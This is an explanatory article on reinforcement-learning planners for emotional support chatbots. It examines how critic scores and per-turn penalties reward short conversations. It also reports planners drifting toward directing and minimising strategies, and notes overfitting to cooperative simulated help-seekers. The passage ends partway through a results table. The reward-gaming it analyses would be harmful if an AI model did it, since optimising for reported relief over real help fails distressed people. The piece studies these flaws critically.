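# Emotional support planners rewarded for reducing reported distress

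## How an emotional support planner works

An emotional support chatbot is meant to reduce a person's distress through text conversation. In some of these chatbots, a planner picks the next strategy, which is a labelled type of conversational move such as a question, a reflection of feelings or a suggestion, and a large language model then writes a reply that uses it. Researchers often train the planner on simulated conversations, in which one language model, the simulated help-seeker, plays a person with a problem. Another model, the critic, assesses from the conversation whether that person now feels better. This assessment becomes the reward, the number that training is designed to increase.

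The method developed between 2021 and 2024, starting with a dataset of human support conversations. Four planners followed, two of which their designers tested on emotional support. In *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran all four and reported that they favoured a few strategies. When the experimenters added harmful strategies to the options, planners for emotional support used the directing and minimising ones more often as training went on.

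### ESConv and its eight strategies

The list of strategies comes from ESConv, a dataset that Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) built with crowdworkers and described in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. It is meant to reflect the support that friends, relatives or peers give each other, not professional counselling. Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training tutorial. Before each chat, help-seekers named a problem (most often ongoing depression, a job crisis or a break-up), described their situation and rated the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5. They rated it again afterwards. Supporters had to select a strategy before typing each message, and later planners automate this process of choosing a strategy and then writing the message.

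The 2021 paper reports 1,053 conversations of about 30 messages each. Planner researchers use a larger version. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,300 cases, with 1,040 used for training and 130 for the final test.

Average emotional intensity fell from 4.04 before the conversations to 2.14 after them. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the support worked, and perhaps it did, but the figure somewhat overstates the supporters' effect. A drop of at least one point was one criterion for keeping a conversation in the dataset, and there was no comparison group.

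The eight strategies appear below, with examples adapted from the paper and each strategy's share of the supporters' messages.

| Strategy | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Could you tell me more about how you felt then?" | 20.9% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | "So it seems to you that everyone ignores you?" | 5.9% |
| Reflection of feelings | "I can tell how anxious this makes you." | 7.8% |
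| Self-disclosure | "I'm the same, I never know how to talk to strangers." | 9.4% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | "You've worked hard, and I think you'll manage it." | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | "Would you like to try a few deep breaths?" | 15.6% |
| Information | "Studies have found that sleeping well before an exam helps." | 6.1% |
| Others | "Happy to help!" | 18.1% |

Nothing on this list is harmful in itself. The definition of "providing suggestions" includes a warning against telling people what to do.

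The strategies draw on the three-stage model of helping in Clara Hill's textbook *Helping Skills*. The helper first gets clients to explore their thoughts and feelings (exploration). Clients then come to understand the reasons for them (insight) and make the changes they want (action). Someone afraid of losing a job might recognise during exploration that their real worry is the rent, connect their panic to a parent's long unemployment during insight, and call the landlord during action. ESConv draws on the textbook's third edition, from 2009, which combines client-centred, psychoanalytic and cognitive behavioural theory.

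Liu and colleagues replaced the middle stage, insight, with "comforting". Insight usually means reinterpreting someone's behaviour and feelings, which they thought too difficult and risky for inexperienced supporters. For the same reason, they left out challenging, the skill of pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs that a person has not noticed. This was a sensible precaution with crowdworkers, but a planner limited to the ESConv strategies can explore, comfort and advise without having any strategy designed to help people understand why they feel as they do.

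Later researchers have found ESConv's list of strategies too limited. *ESCoT* (2024) added six of Hill's skills on the advice of experienced counsellors, including summarising, asking for specifics and assigning homework. The review *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026) judges ESConv insufficient for real-world situations and for the full range of counselling strategies.

The order of the stages matters because advice given before exploration may be irrelevant, and Liu and colleagues warn that it can offend or even harm. But they did not mean the order to be rigid. Hill allows helpers to adjust the stages to the person, and the sixth edition of *Helping Skills: Facilitating Exploration, Insight, and Action* moves from stages to more fluid goals. In ESConv, supporters mostly asked questions early and made suggestions late, and they offered reassurance fairly evenly throughout.

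Liu and colleagues also found some evidence that the timing of strategies matters. They trained a chatbot to imitate the supporters' choices of strategy, without using any reward, and compared it with a version that picked strategies at random in the same overall proportions. Across 100 conversations, human participants preferred the imitating chatbot in 56 and the random one in 36.

### The training loop

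Deng and colleagues thought imitation inadequate, because a planner that copies fixed transcripts never has to bring a whole conversation to a good end. They turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and adjusts itself according to the rewards that follow. This needs a few terms. The state is the conversation so far. The action is the strategy that the planner picks for the next turn. An episode is one complete simulated conversation. The policy is the planner's rule for choosing: given any state, it assigns a probability to each of the eight strategies. Training looks for the policy π with the largest expected sum of rewards over an episode:

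$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at turn $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r$ the reward and $T$ the last turn. The sum includes only the critic's verdict and a small penalty for each turn without success. The planner therefore gets no signal that a way of comforting people is bad for them unless the critic's verdict reflects it.

An episode starts with a case from ESConv, consisting of an emotion, a type of problem and the original help-seeker's description of the situation. One language model plays a patient with this problem and opens with that description. The planner reads the message and picks a strategy, which a lookup table converts into a one-sentence instruction. For "question", the instruction is that the therapist asks the patient to elaborate on the situation. A second language model, playing the therapist, receives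 the instruction and the conversation and writes a reply. The patient model then answers without seeing which strategy the planner chose. Each reply must be a single short sentence.

The critic then reads the exchange and answers a multiple-choice question about whether the patient's issue has been solved. The four answers range from the patient feeling worse to the issue being solved, and each corresponds to a number. Because a language model may answer differently each time, the program repeats the question ten times and takes the average. If the average passes a threshold, the episode ends as a success. If not, the planner picks another strategy and the conversation continues. An episode that hasn't succeeded after eight turns counts as a failure.

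At the end of the episode, the algorithm updates the planner. For each choice, it adds up the rewards from that point to the end of the conversation and uses the total to make the choice more or less probable in similar situations. Unlike judging replies one at a time, this method can in principle credit an opening question for relief that comes three turns later. Deng and colleagues ran 1,000 such episodes. The same model, a 2023 version of ChatGPT, played the therapist, the patient and the critic, and no person took part in this phase.

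ESConv's description of "providing suggestions" includes a warning against telling people what to do. The loop's instruction omits that warning and only has the therapist provide suggestions on the situation, so whether a suggestion is worded as an offer or an order depends on the language model.

Judging by the test results, the finished planner's success seems to come mostly from simulation rather than from the human supporters. Deng and colleagues first trained the planner to imitate the choices in ESConv and then trained it in the loop. Imitation alone gave a success rate (the share of simulated conversations that the critic judges successful within the turn limit) of 73.1%, below the 76.9% of ChatGPT with no planner. Both phases together gave 84.6%. The loop without any imitation gave 83.8%, so the human examples added less than one percentage point. These scores come from the same kind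 of simulated patient and critic that the planner trained with, so they don't directly measure how well it helps people.

One case that Deng and colleagues print in full illustrates the result. The patient has read an email about cost-cutting and fears for their job. The trained planner chose a reflection of feelings, then reassurance, then suggestions. In the last step, the therapist made no actual suggestion, but told the patient that they were not alone and that the two of them would work on ways to cope. The patient said they were ready to do that, and the conversation ended after three turns. ChatGPT without a planner took seven turns on the same case, and the patient brought up sleepless nights and the fear of not being able to support a family. Neither came up in the shorter conversation, in which the planner never asked a question. Deng and colleagues present the three turns as a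 sign of efficiency. This is only one example, but the planner may have neglected the exploration stage of Hill's model.

### Four planners

This planner is called PPDPP, for "plug-and-play dialogue policy planner". It is a small language model, RoBERTa-large, attached to a much larger one whose parameters stay fixed. Training therefore takes relatively little compute, and developers can swap in a different planner for another task, such as haggling over a price or teaching Italian. After training, the simulated help-seeker and the critic are no longer used, and the planner picks each strategy directly from the conversation. Any preferences it learned during training remain in its parameters. When human annotators compared PPDPP with a rival called Ask-an-Expert, PPDPP won on helpful suggestions by 52% to 12%, with the rest ties, but lost on comforting by 14% to 27%.

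TRIP, introduced in *Strength Lies in Differences!* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), adds a language model prompted to infer what the user wants and will probably do next. A small trainable planner receives both inferences along with the conversation. It is trained against 40 simulated users with different personalities and decision-making styles, whereas PPDPP uses a single simulator. The reward works much as it does in PPDPP. Zhang and colleagues designed TRIP for bargaining and for persuading people to give to charity, where the two sides want different things, and tested it only on those tasks. Inferring what will persuade a reluctant donor differs from inferring what a distressed person needs, even if the method is the same.

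GDP-Zero, introduced in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023), requires no training. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Before each reply, the system picks a strategy to test, has a language model write both its own next line and the user's response, and estimates how likely the conversation is to succeed from there. It repeats this many times, favouring strategies that have scored well but giving a bonus to those it has seldom tried, and then uses the strategy it tried most often. It generates the simulated lines afresh when it revisits a branch, so that one implausible reply does not distort everything after it. The same language model proposes the strategies, plays the user and supplies the estimates, so its biases affect every step.

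Yu and colleagues tested GDP-Zero only on charity persuasion, where crowdworkers rated it more convincing and less manipulative than plain ChatGPT. They said they had not used ESConv because participants would have to pretend to need emotional support, and the outcome might not be genuine. Huang and colleagues applied GDP-Zero and TRIP to emotional support, after giving all four planners the same set of strategies and the same form of reward. The emotional support results for GDP-Zero and TRIP therefore describe adapted versions, in a use that the planners' designers had not tested.

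*Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces DPDP, which combines a trained policy with search. The design borrows the psychological idea of fast and slow thinking. A small policy like PPDPP's makes the easy choices. When the probabilities of its top two strategies are close, the choice counts as uncertain and the system switches to a tree search like GDP-Zero's, which may need ten times as many calls to the language model. Training has two phases. First, the critic scores every turn of the human conversations in ESConv, and the policy learns to imitate the higher-scoring choices more strongly. The policy then trains on simulated conversations in which the search picks the strategies.

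On ESConv, the fast policy alone had a success rate of 90.0% and took an average of 3.61 turns. Searching at every turn raised the success rate to 99.2% and cut the average to 2.13 turns. Human annotators who compared 50 conversations preferred the fast policy to PPDPP overall. He and colleagues noticed that the fast policy tended to give advice, while PPDPP tended to express empathy, and they suggest that practical advice may be more valuable in counselling. They distrust the near-perfect scores because two turns are unlikely to resolve anyone's problem. They attribute the short conversations to a critic that misjudged the patient's state and ended treatment too soon.

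## How reported distress becomes a reward that favours short conversations

He et al. attributed DPDP's two-turn conversations to a critic that misjudged the patient. PPDPP, the planner they built on, can end a conversation early even when the critic judges correctly. This follows from the scores Deng et al. gave to the critic's answers and the small penalty they put on every unfinished turn.

### Scoring the critic's answers

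The critic's four possible answers have these scores:

| Critic's answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "No, the Patient feels worse." | −1.0 |
| "No, the Patient feels the same." | −0.5 |
| "No, but the Patient feels better." | 0.5 |
| "Yes, the Patient's issue has been solved." | 1.0 |

A conversation succeeds when the average of the ten answers reaches a threshold of 0.5.

That threshold equals the score for "better", so it matters whether an average of exactly 0.5 counts. In the main text of Deng and colleagues' paper, the conversation ends when the average is "not less than" the threshold, but the formula in the appendix requires it to be greater. If all ten answers are "No, but the Patient feels better", the average is exactly 0.5. Under the main text's rule, the conversation ends and the planner earns 0.5 for a success, even though none of the answers was "solved". Under the appendix's rule,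 the conversation continues and the planner is penalised 0.1 for the turn. Even under the appendix's rule, though, one "solved" and nine "better" answers are enough to end the conversation, because they average 0.55.

The other two tasks in the paper suggest that the main text has the intended rule. For haggling and for teaching Italian, the threshold is 1.0, the highest average possible, so a rule that required a conversation to exceed it could never be met. The program may use a different comparison for each task, though. The tutoring task also shows how low the threshold for emotional support is. A student who translates part of a sentence correctly scores 0.5, the same as a patient who feels better, but the lesson continues until the critic's answers all confirm a complete translation. Partial progress ends the conversation only in emotional support, and Deng and colleagues give no reason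 for the difference.

Negative answers count for more than "solved" answers. If the rest are "better", it takes two "solved" answers to cancel one "the same", and three to cancel one "worse". The conversation will therefore usually continue if the critic is quite uncertain about the patient's state.

Deng and colleagues also checked the critic against human labels. On emotional support conversations, its F1 score, which measures agreement on a scale up to 100, was 93.4 with ten answers and 88.2 with one. This suggests that the critic's judgements of a simulated patient's state are similar to a human reader's. But it doesn't show that the conversation should have ended, since a patient can really feel better even though the problem hasn't been addressed.

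### The cost of another turn

The planner receives a penalty of 0.1 for every turn that leaves the average below the threshold. The penalty is meant to promote efficiency, and it has some merit. In the paper's examples, ChatGPT without a planner tends to rephrase the patient's worry repeatedly, which Deng and colleagues consider less useful once the worst of the emotion has passed.

On the last turn, the planner receives the critic's average itself, whether the conversation succeeded or ran out of turns. If $v$ is that average and $T$ the number of turns, the total is:

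$$R = v - 0.1\,(T-1)$$

The paper contains no worked totals. The sums below apply its rule without the 0.999 discount factor, which would change them by less than 0.01.

| Final average | Ends at turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A conversation that ends at turn 2 with an average of 0.7 returns 0.6, the same as one that ends at turn 5 with a perfect 1.0. An average of 0.7 could mean six answers of "better" and four of "solved". The planner would then get the same return as for a unanimous "solved" three turns later, even though most of the critic's answers were that the issue is not solved. An extra turn raises the return only if it changes more than two of the ten answers from "better" to "solved".

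The planner can rarely make that exchange, because the conversation stops the first time the average reaches the threshold. If a patient feels better at turn 2 and would have worked out what to do by turn 5, the program records the relief and never simulates the later turns. The planner would earn 1.0 at turn 5 only if the patient stayed below the threshold for four turns and then went straight to "solved". People who improve gradually don't follow that pattern, so the reward almost never reflects what they would have gained from a longer conversation.

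The penalty also falls most heavily on the opening, because the total for each choice includes every later reward. In a conversation that ends at turn 7 with an average of 0.5, the final choice gets credit for 0.5, but six penalties reduce the opening choice's total to −0.1. As the paper describes the method, a negative total makes a choice less probable, so training would discourage the opening of a conversation that the critic judged a success. Yet the opening is the time for exploration, when a good question may take several turns to help.

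Each turn before the last carries a penalty of 0.1 whether the patient feels the same or worse, so a painful question is penalised only for taking up a turn. Some chatbots are trained as a whole, rather than just their planners, with a reward based on a final emotion score, which raises different problems.

DPDP's reward differs from PPDPP's. As He and colleagues describe it, each turn earns the critic's average score, so a turn that leaves the patient feeling the same loses 0.5 and one that makes them feel worse loses 1.0. DPDP therefore penalises a painful question much more heavily than PPDPP does. But "better" scores only 0.1. If He and colleagues kept PPDPP's threshold of 0.5, at least five of the critic's ten answers would have to be "solved" before a conversation could end. An accurate verdict of "better" would not be enough, which fits their view that the critic was misjudging patients.

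### The job-loss conversation

In the job-loss case, PPDPP's conversation ended at turn 3, when the critic judged it a success because the patient said they were ready to work on ways to cope. By then PPDPP had offered acknowledgement, reassurance and a general promise of help.

Deng and colleagues don't report the critic's scores for this case, but the reward rule limits what the returns could have been. A success at turn 3 returns between 0.3 and 0.8. The seven-turn conversation with plain ChatGPT could have returned at most 0.4, with all ten answers "solved". The shorter conversation therefore has the higher return if its average score is above 0.6, which takes only three "solved" answers and seven "better" ones.

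But the patient had only agreed to start. Other systems' conversations about the same case ended at a similar point. With ProCoT, which has the language model analyse the patient's state before choosing a strategy, the conversation ended after four turns, when the patient said they would appreciate help developing ways to manage the fear. With ICL-AIF, in which a second language model coaches the therapist, it ended after five turns, with the patient ready to work on finding peace of mind.

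The seven-turn conversation was no more conclusive. The therapist offered no specific help with the patient's sleepless nights or family worries, and by the end the patient was only "ready to begin this journey of self-discovery". The extra turns revealed more of the patient's problem but did not solve it. Ask-an-Expert, in which a second model advises the therapist at every turn, also took seven turns, but its patient learned how to begin a mindfulness exercise.

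The clearest example of a conversation ending early comes from DPDP. He et al. ran its fast policy, without search, on the same case. The therapist listed some ways to manage anxiety, such as exercise and keeping a routine, and asked whether the patient wanted to discuss anything else. The patient wanted to talk about building resilience and about other careers in case they lost the job. The conversation stopped there, after five of a possible eight turns, so the critic must have judged it a success.

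These versions of a single case show that the critic can treat willingness to accept help as if the help had already worked, but one case isn't enough to tell how often conversations end this way.

### What human judges preferred

Three human annotators compared PPDPP's responses with those of three other systems, and their judgments were mixed but mostly favoured PPDPP. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that PPDPP won and lost, and the rest were ties.

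| PPDPP against | Exploring the problem | Comforting | Suggestions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-an-Expert | 31 to 15 | 14 to 27 | 52 to 12 | 34 to 24 |
| ProCoT | 27 to 21 | 34 to 20 | 38 to 15 | 30 to 11 |
| ICL-AIF | 35 to 12 | 32 to 28 | 33 to 29 | 29 to 22 |

PPDPP lost only on comforting, where Ask-an-Expert did better. Deng and colleagues explain that the expert model mostly recommended empathetic strategies, and they argue that a support system should also explore and solve the user's problem. Their argument is reasonable and is consistent with PPDPP's lead on suggestions.

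The first column is evidence against PPDPP neglecting exploration. Annotators found it more helpful than all three rivals in exploring and identifying the problem, even though it asked no question in the job-loss case. That case may be unrepresentative, or the rivals may have explored even less. There were also many ties, so the differences are less decisive than they would look from the wins alone.

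The comparison can't show whether PPDPP's conversations ended too soon, because nobody asked the annotators that. They were also judging support for someone else's problem. For comforting, they were told to decide which assistant was better at "comforting you", but the distress in the transcripts belonged to a simulated patient.

### Turns and success rates across planners

Later papers report even shorter conversations. *DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a planner in which a fixed language model shortlists strategies and a small trained network chooses among them. The system also labels the patient's emotion at every turn and passes the labels to the language model and the critic.

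They compare it with earlier systems, including UDP (He and Liu, 2025, *Simulating Before Planning*), which was designed to infer a patient's personality during the conversation. The table gives their figures for ESConv.

| System | Average turns | Success rate | Model playing therapist and patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 5.10 | 76.9% | GPT-3.5 |
| PPDPP | 4.56 | 84.6% | GPT-3.5 |
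| DPDP, searching at every turn | 2.13 | 99.2% | GPT-3.5 |
| DialogXpert | 2.31 | 98.8% | Qwen2.5 14B |
| UDP | 7.59 | 83.2% | GPT-4o mini |

These results don't reliably rank the planners, because Rakib and colleagues copied the other planners' results from the original papers instead of running those planners again. They also list PPDPP's model as Vicuna 13B, but Deng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for their main results, as the table shows.

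In DialogXpert, the same language model plays the therapist, the patient and the critic, so replacing GPT-3.5 with Qwen changes all three. A higher success rate might come from a better planner, a patient who is easier to satisfy or a more lenient critic.

UDP's conversations look slow partly because its test for ending them is harder to pass. He and Liu allow ten turns instead of eight, set the threshold at 0.6 and score "better" at only 0.1. Ten answers of "better" would end a conversation under PPDPP's main rule but fall far below UDP's threshold. He and Liu also add a fifth answer, "accepted", which scores 1.0, the same as "solved".

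He and Liu also tested PPDPP on simulated patients with different personalities, and its success rate varied widely. It succeeded with 92.4% of patients described as open and 56.3% of those described as conservative, and with 87.9% of extraverts and 60.9% of introverts. The gap between open and conservative patients is wider than the gap between plain prompting and DialogXpert in the table, so a success rate depends as much on the simulated patients as on the planner.

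Comparisons within a single study are more informative because the patient and the critic stay the same. In PPDPP, reinforcement learning cut the average conversation from 5.24 turns to 4.56. Part of that drop may reflect fewer failed conversations. The paper's definition is unclear on whether these count as eight turns. If they do, the average for successful conversations fell only from about 4.2 turns to 3.9.

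The effect is larger in DialogXpert, where reinforcement learning cut the average conversation from 4.13 turns to 2.70 with Vicuna 13B and from 4.04 to 2.49 with Qwen 1.8B. Fewer failed conversations can explain only part of those drops.

DPDP offers another useful comparison because He and colleagues varied how often it searched. The search favours strategies that the critic scores highly, so searching more often optimises more strongly for the critic's score.

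| Share of turns with search | Average turns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.61 | 90.0% |
| 21.9% | 3.42 | 91.5% |
| 46.5% | 2.95 | 96.9% |
| 68.3% | 2.72 | 97.7% |
| 100% | 2.13 | 99.2% |

Emotional support conversations became steadily shorter as the share of search rose. Conversations in the tutoring task, where the critic can check a translation, did not. They averaged 2.24 turns without search and 2.49 with search at every turn. The contrast is suggestive, but tutoring conversations were already short, and He and colleagues think the task needs less planning.

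In haggling, a higher success rate can hide worse deals, which can be checked because the price measures quality separately. With DPDP's fast policy, 74.5% of negotiations ended in a deal, after an average of 5.03 turns, and the buyer got 41% of the way from the seller's price to the buyer's target. Searching at every turn raised the share of deals to 97.3% and cut the average to 2.78 turns, but the buyer got only 27% of the way. He and colleagues suggest that the search leads to more compromise, perhaps because it stops once the benefit passes a set threshold. Emotional support has no price to check, so a similar loss of quality would not appear in the results.

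The penalty for each turn doesn't always shorten conversations. When Deng and colleagues trained PPDPP to haggle, reinforcement learning barely changed the average conversation length, from 5.57 turns to 5.62, while the buyer's gain rose from 23% to 34%. Holding out for a better price increased the final reward in haggling, but an emotional support conversation ends as soon as the patient seems well enough, so the planner has less to gain from continuing.

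### Why shorter conversations don't prove steering

PPDPP can't choose to end a conversation, because none of its eight strategies is saying goodbye. During training, the program stops the conversation when the critic's average reaches the threshold. After training, there is no critic, and the person decides when to leave. The planner can influence the ending only by choosing strategies that tend to lead to an expression of relief sooner.

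The reward creates pressure towards short conversations, and the shorter conversations are consistent with that pressure. But a planner that had become better at helping would also be expected to produce shorter conversations, and brief support can be good. In a comparison by Rakib and colleagues, four annotators judged 20 conversations and preferred DialogXpert to PPDPP by 51% to 41% overall, and by 60% to 35% on exploring the problem. This suggests that shorter conversations need not look worse to a reader, although 20 is a small sample.

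There is better evidence that critics end conversations too early than that planners learn to bring about early endings. The *DialogXpert* (2025) preprint acknowledges that its critic sometimes ended conversations too early on ESConv. He et al. found the same problem in DPDP and say that PPDPP has similar issues. They also point out that the critic's errors affect the rewards used in training as well as the final scores. The papers on PPDPP, DPDP and DialogXpert don't measure whether the planners learned to bring about early endings.

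One way to test the effect of the penalty for each turn would be to train two otherwise identical planners, with and without it, and compare the strategies they use just before a conversation ends. Another would be to give the simulated patient a second worry, which the patient mentions only if the therapist asks, and count how often each planner discovers it. If the planner trained with the penalty missed that worry more often, the shorter conversations would have served the patient worse.

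Simulated conversations stop once the patient seems better, so PPDPP learns nothing from reinforcement learning about what to do next. Its only examples of later support come from the human conversations it first learned to imitate, and that imitation training made little difference to its results. A real person may well keep talking after feeling a little better, as the patient who asked about other careers was trying to do.

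## How planners learn the preferences of a simulated help-seeker

During training, a planner earns a high reward for any strategy that reliably makes the simulated help-seeker report feeling better, whether or not it would help a real person. How much this matters depends on how realistic the simulated help-seeker is and how much the planner's choices change when a different language model plays that role.

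### How realistic simulated help-seekers are

Without special instructions, language models tend to play easy patients. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, describe the usual character as someone who explains the problem clearly, answers questions constructively and accepts reassurance within a few turns. To find out what this character leaves out, they asked eight counsellors, all with doctoral-level training in psychology and at least three years of practice, to play clients who are hard to help. Each counsellor talked to three Chinese support systems for up to 100 turns, without knowing which systems they were, then rated the conversations and gave an interview of about 45 minutes.

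The clients they played gave minimal answers, rejected help or kept back the main problem. Some had unstable emotions or saw everything in absolute terms, and some gave indirect signs of being at risk. In one of the printed conversations, a student feels depressed but can't say why. When the system thanks the student for their trust, the student replies that they don't trust it at all. Deep breathing doesn't help. The student mentions self-harm only after more than a dozen messages, and the system responds by apologising for a question that may have caused discomfort. PPDPP's training conversations are limited to eight turns, so one would have ended long before the student mentioned self-harm.

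Yang and colleagues then built a simulated version of these clients. It tracks the character's emotion from turn to turn and has settings for how much the character engages, resists and discloses. For comparison, they used a cooperative character whose prompt contains only a profile and a situation. Both characters talked to 17 systems about the same 50 cases, and another language model rated the conversations from 1 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the best overall results with the difficult character, but it scored only 1.52 for improving that character's mood, compared with 4.88 for the cooperative one.

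A good score with a cooperative character is therefore weak evidence that a system can cope with a difficult one, although the difficult character may be too difficult. The counsellors had tried eight of the 17 systems themselves, and the table compares their mood improvement ratings with those from the two simulations.

| System | Counsellors playing difficult clients | Cooperative character | Difficult character |
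|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 3.67 | 4.04 | 1.14 |
| EmoLLM | 3.33 | 2.70 | 1.00 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 3.00 | 3.24 | 1.02 |
| SimPsyBot | 2.67 | 3.20 | 1.00 |
| MindChat | 2.33 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| MeChat | 1.67 | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| CPsyCounX | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| PsyChat | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Average | 2.38 | 2.27 | 1.03 |

On average, the counsellors' ratings are close to those for the cooperative character and more than twice those for the difficult one. The comparison is rough, because each counsellor figure comes from only three conversations and the counsellors rated their own chats, while a language model rated the simulated ones. Still, it gives little reason to think that the difficult character responds to support as the counsellors' clients did. For mood improvement, the rank correlation between the model's ratings for the difficult character and the counsellors' ratings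 was only 0.09. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model giving nearly every system the lowest possible score, which left almost nothing to rank.

The simulation's design accounts for some of this low mood. At each turn, the character's emotion must worsen with 30% probability, and the instructions present the supporter's latest reply as the cause. If these chances are independent, a ten-turn conversation has a 97% chance of at least one forced decline, however good the support is. When this emotional volatility was the only difficulty, SoulChat2.0's mood score fell from 3.24 to 1.10. It fell to 1.90 with resistance alone and to 2.92 with limited disclosure alone.

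The scores also depended on which language model played the difficult character. The same support system, SoulChat2.0, scored 1.96 for helpfulness when GPT-4o played the character, 1.34 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.08 with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

Another way to make a simulated help-seeker more realistic is to train it on what people actually write. For *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, Heo, Jin and Jo (2026) collected 11,066 conversations from large Reddit communities where people seek support. They described each help-seeker by nine features, including resistance, self-disclosure, message length and swearing, and trained a small language model to write the next message from a person with those features.

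Three graduate students in clinical psychology compared the Reddit simulator's conversations with those of three earlier simulators. They preferred the Reddit simulator in 69.5% of comparisons, averaged over naturalness, authenticity and psychological plausibility. This lead is clear but somewhat uncertain, because all three students agreed in only 27% to 37% of cases, depending on the criterion. Two of them agreed with each other far more often than either did with the third.

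The difference in tone is easier to measure. Heo and colleagues scored the sentiment of the help-seekers' messages from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The Reddit simulator averaged −0.05, while the four earlier simulators they tested each averaged above 0.7. The scoring relies on positive and negative words, so polite thanks may account for part of the gap. But a critic receives the same polite thanks as input, so a planner trained with such a character could probably produce relief easily.

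It is also hard to get a model to play a difficult character through prompting alone. When Heo and colleagues specified a level of resistance or self-disclosure in the prompt, models without special training scored only around 0.2 for showing it, where 1 is a perfect match. Their own simulator scored just over 0.4, which is still far from reliable.

Heo and colleagues also checked whether support systems did worse with the Reddit simulator or whether the automatic judge gave them lower scores just because the help-seeker was unhappy. Two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 conversations. On a scale from 1 to 5, they scored the systems' suggestions 1.58 points lower with the Reddit simulator than with a more cooperative one. The automatic judge's scores differed by 1.07 points. The drop therefore seems real, but its size may not be typical, because the researchers chose the conversations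 to cover a range of score differences. In the low-scoring conversations, systems kept apologising to resistant help-seekers and questioning disengaged ones.

The Reddit data is also biased, because it includes only conversations with at least five turns and enough upvotes. This leaves out people who gave up after one unhelpful reply. Their conversations would be especially useful for training a planner, because their silence is a sign that the support failed.

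Deng and colleagues had a narrower aim when they checked PPDPP's simulation. The agreement they found between the critic and human readers shows only that the critic labels a transcript much as a person would. Even if a simulated patient's replies were perfectly natural and the critic labelled every one correctly, the same support might not make a real person with the same problem feel any better. Neither of the 2026 studies directly tests whether it would, because a counsellor playing a client is still acting and a Reddit thread can't show how its author would have responded to a different reply.

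PPDPP's patient was also unusually predictable, because Deng and colleagues set the model to always respond to the same conversation in the same way. They tried other language models as the therapist, and training improved the results with each. But the same version of ChatGPT played the patient and the critic every time, so the experiment couldn't show whether the planner had learned something about support in general or about this one patient.

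### Measuring bias and variety

Huang and colleagues also varied the patient. They ran PPDPP, TRIP, GDP-Zero and DPDP with three language models, GPT-4.1, LLaMA3-70B and Qwen-32B. They compared these planners with plain prompting, which asks a language model for the most suitable strategy, and with ProCoT, which has the model reason first.

Their first measure is the preference bias score, which compares the strategies that a planner chose with those that suited the context. A higher score means a stronger bias. They take it from earlier work by Kang and colleagues on language models as emotional supporters, and it relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise contests into rankings. Each strategy gets a strength $s$, and the probability that strategy $i$ wins against strategy $j$ is:

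$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

Suppose a planner offers reassurance 15 times when a question would have suited the context, and asks a question 5 times when reassurance would have. Each mistake counts as a win for the strategy the planner chose, so reassurance wins 15 of 20 and gets three times the strength of questions. An unbiased planner would also make mistakes, but equally often in both directions, so the two strengths would be equal.

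Huang and colleagues describe the score in words but give no formula for combining the strengths into one number. They also don't explain how they decided which strategy suited the context. With a human transcript, the supporter's actual choice can serve as the standard, but a newly simulated conversation has no such record. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing planners than for measuring the absolute amount of bias.

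The second measure, Shannon entropy, ignores context and captures only how varied the choices are. If $p_i$ is the share of turns on which the planner uses strategy $i$, the entropy is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A planner that always uses the same strategy has an entropy of 0. One that uses four strategies equally often has an entropy of 2, and eight equally used strategies give 3. Now take a planner that offers reassurance on 70% of turns and divides the rest equally between questions, reflections and suggestions:

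$$H = -(0.7 \log_2 0.7) - 3\,(0.1 \log_2 0.1) \approx 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36$$

The planner uses four strategies, but its entropy is lower than the 2 bits it would have if it used them equally often. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives about 2.6, so its choices are about as varied as if it used two or three strategies equally often.

Based on each strategy's share of messages, the human supporters' strategy use in ESConv had an entropy of about 2.86, close to the maximum of 3. This figure pools hundreds of supporters with different habits, and any one of them may have used a narrower range of strategies.

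Huang and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithm. Base 2 is likelier, because the maximum for eight strategies with natural logarithms is 2.08, and even plain prompting with Qwen-32B exceeds that. But one of ProCoT's results is 3.26, which also exceeds the base-2 maximum of 3. Perhaps ProCoT used strategies that weren't on the list. This unexplained result is a reason for some caution about small differences in entropy.

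### Bias and variety in emotional support

These are the results for emotional support:

| Method | GPT-4.1: bias | GPT-4.1: entropy | LLaMA3-70B: bias | LLaMA3-70B: entropy | Qwen-32B: bias | Qwen-32B: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.54 | 1.85 | 0.73 | 2.13 |
| ProCoT | 1.38 | 1.63 | 1.52 | 2.69 | 1.68 | 3.26 |
| PPDPP | 1.61 | 1.28 | 1.95 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
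| TRIP | 1.80 | 1.20 | 2.16 | 0.87 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
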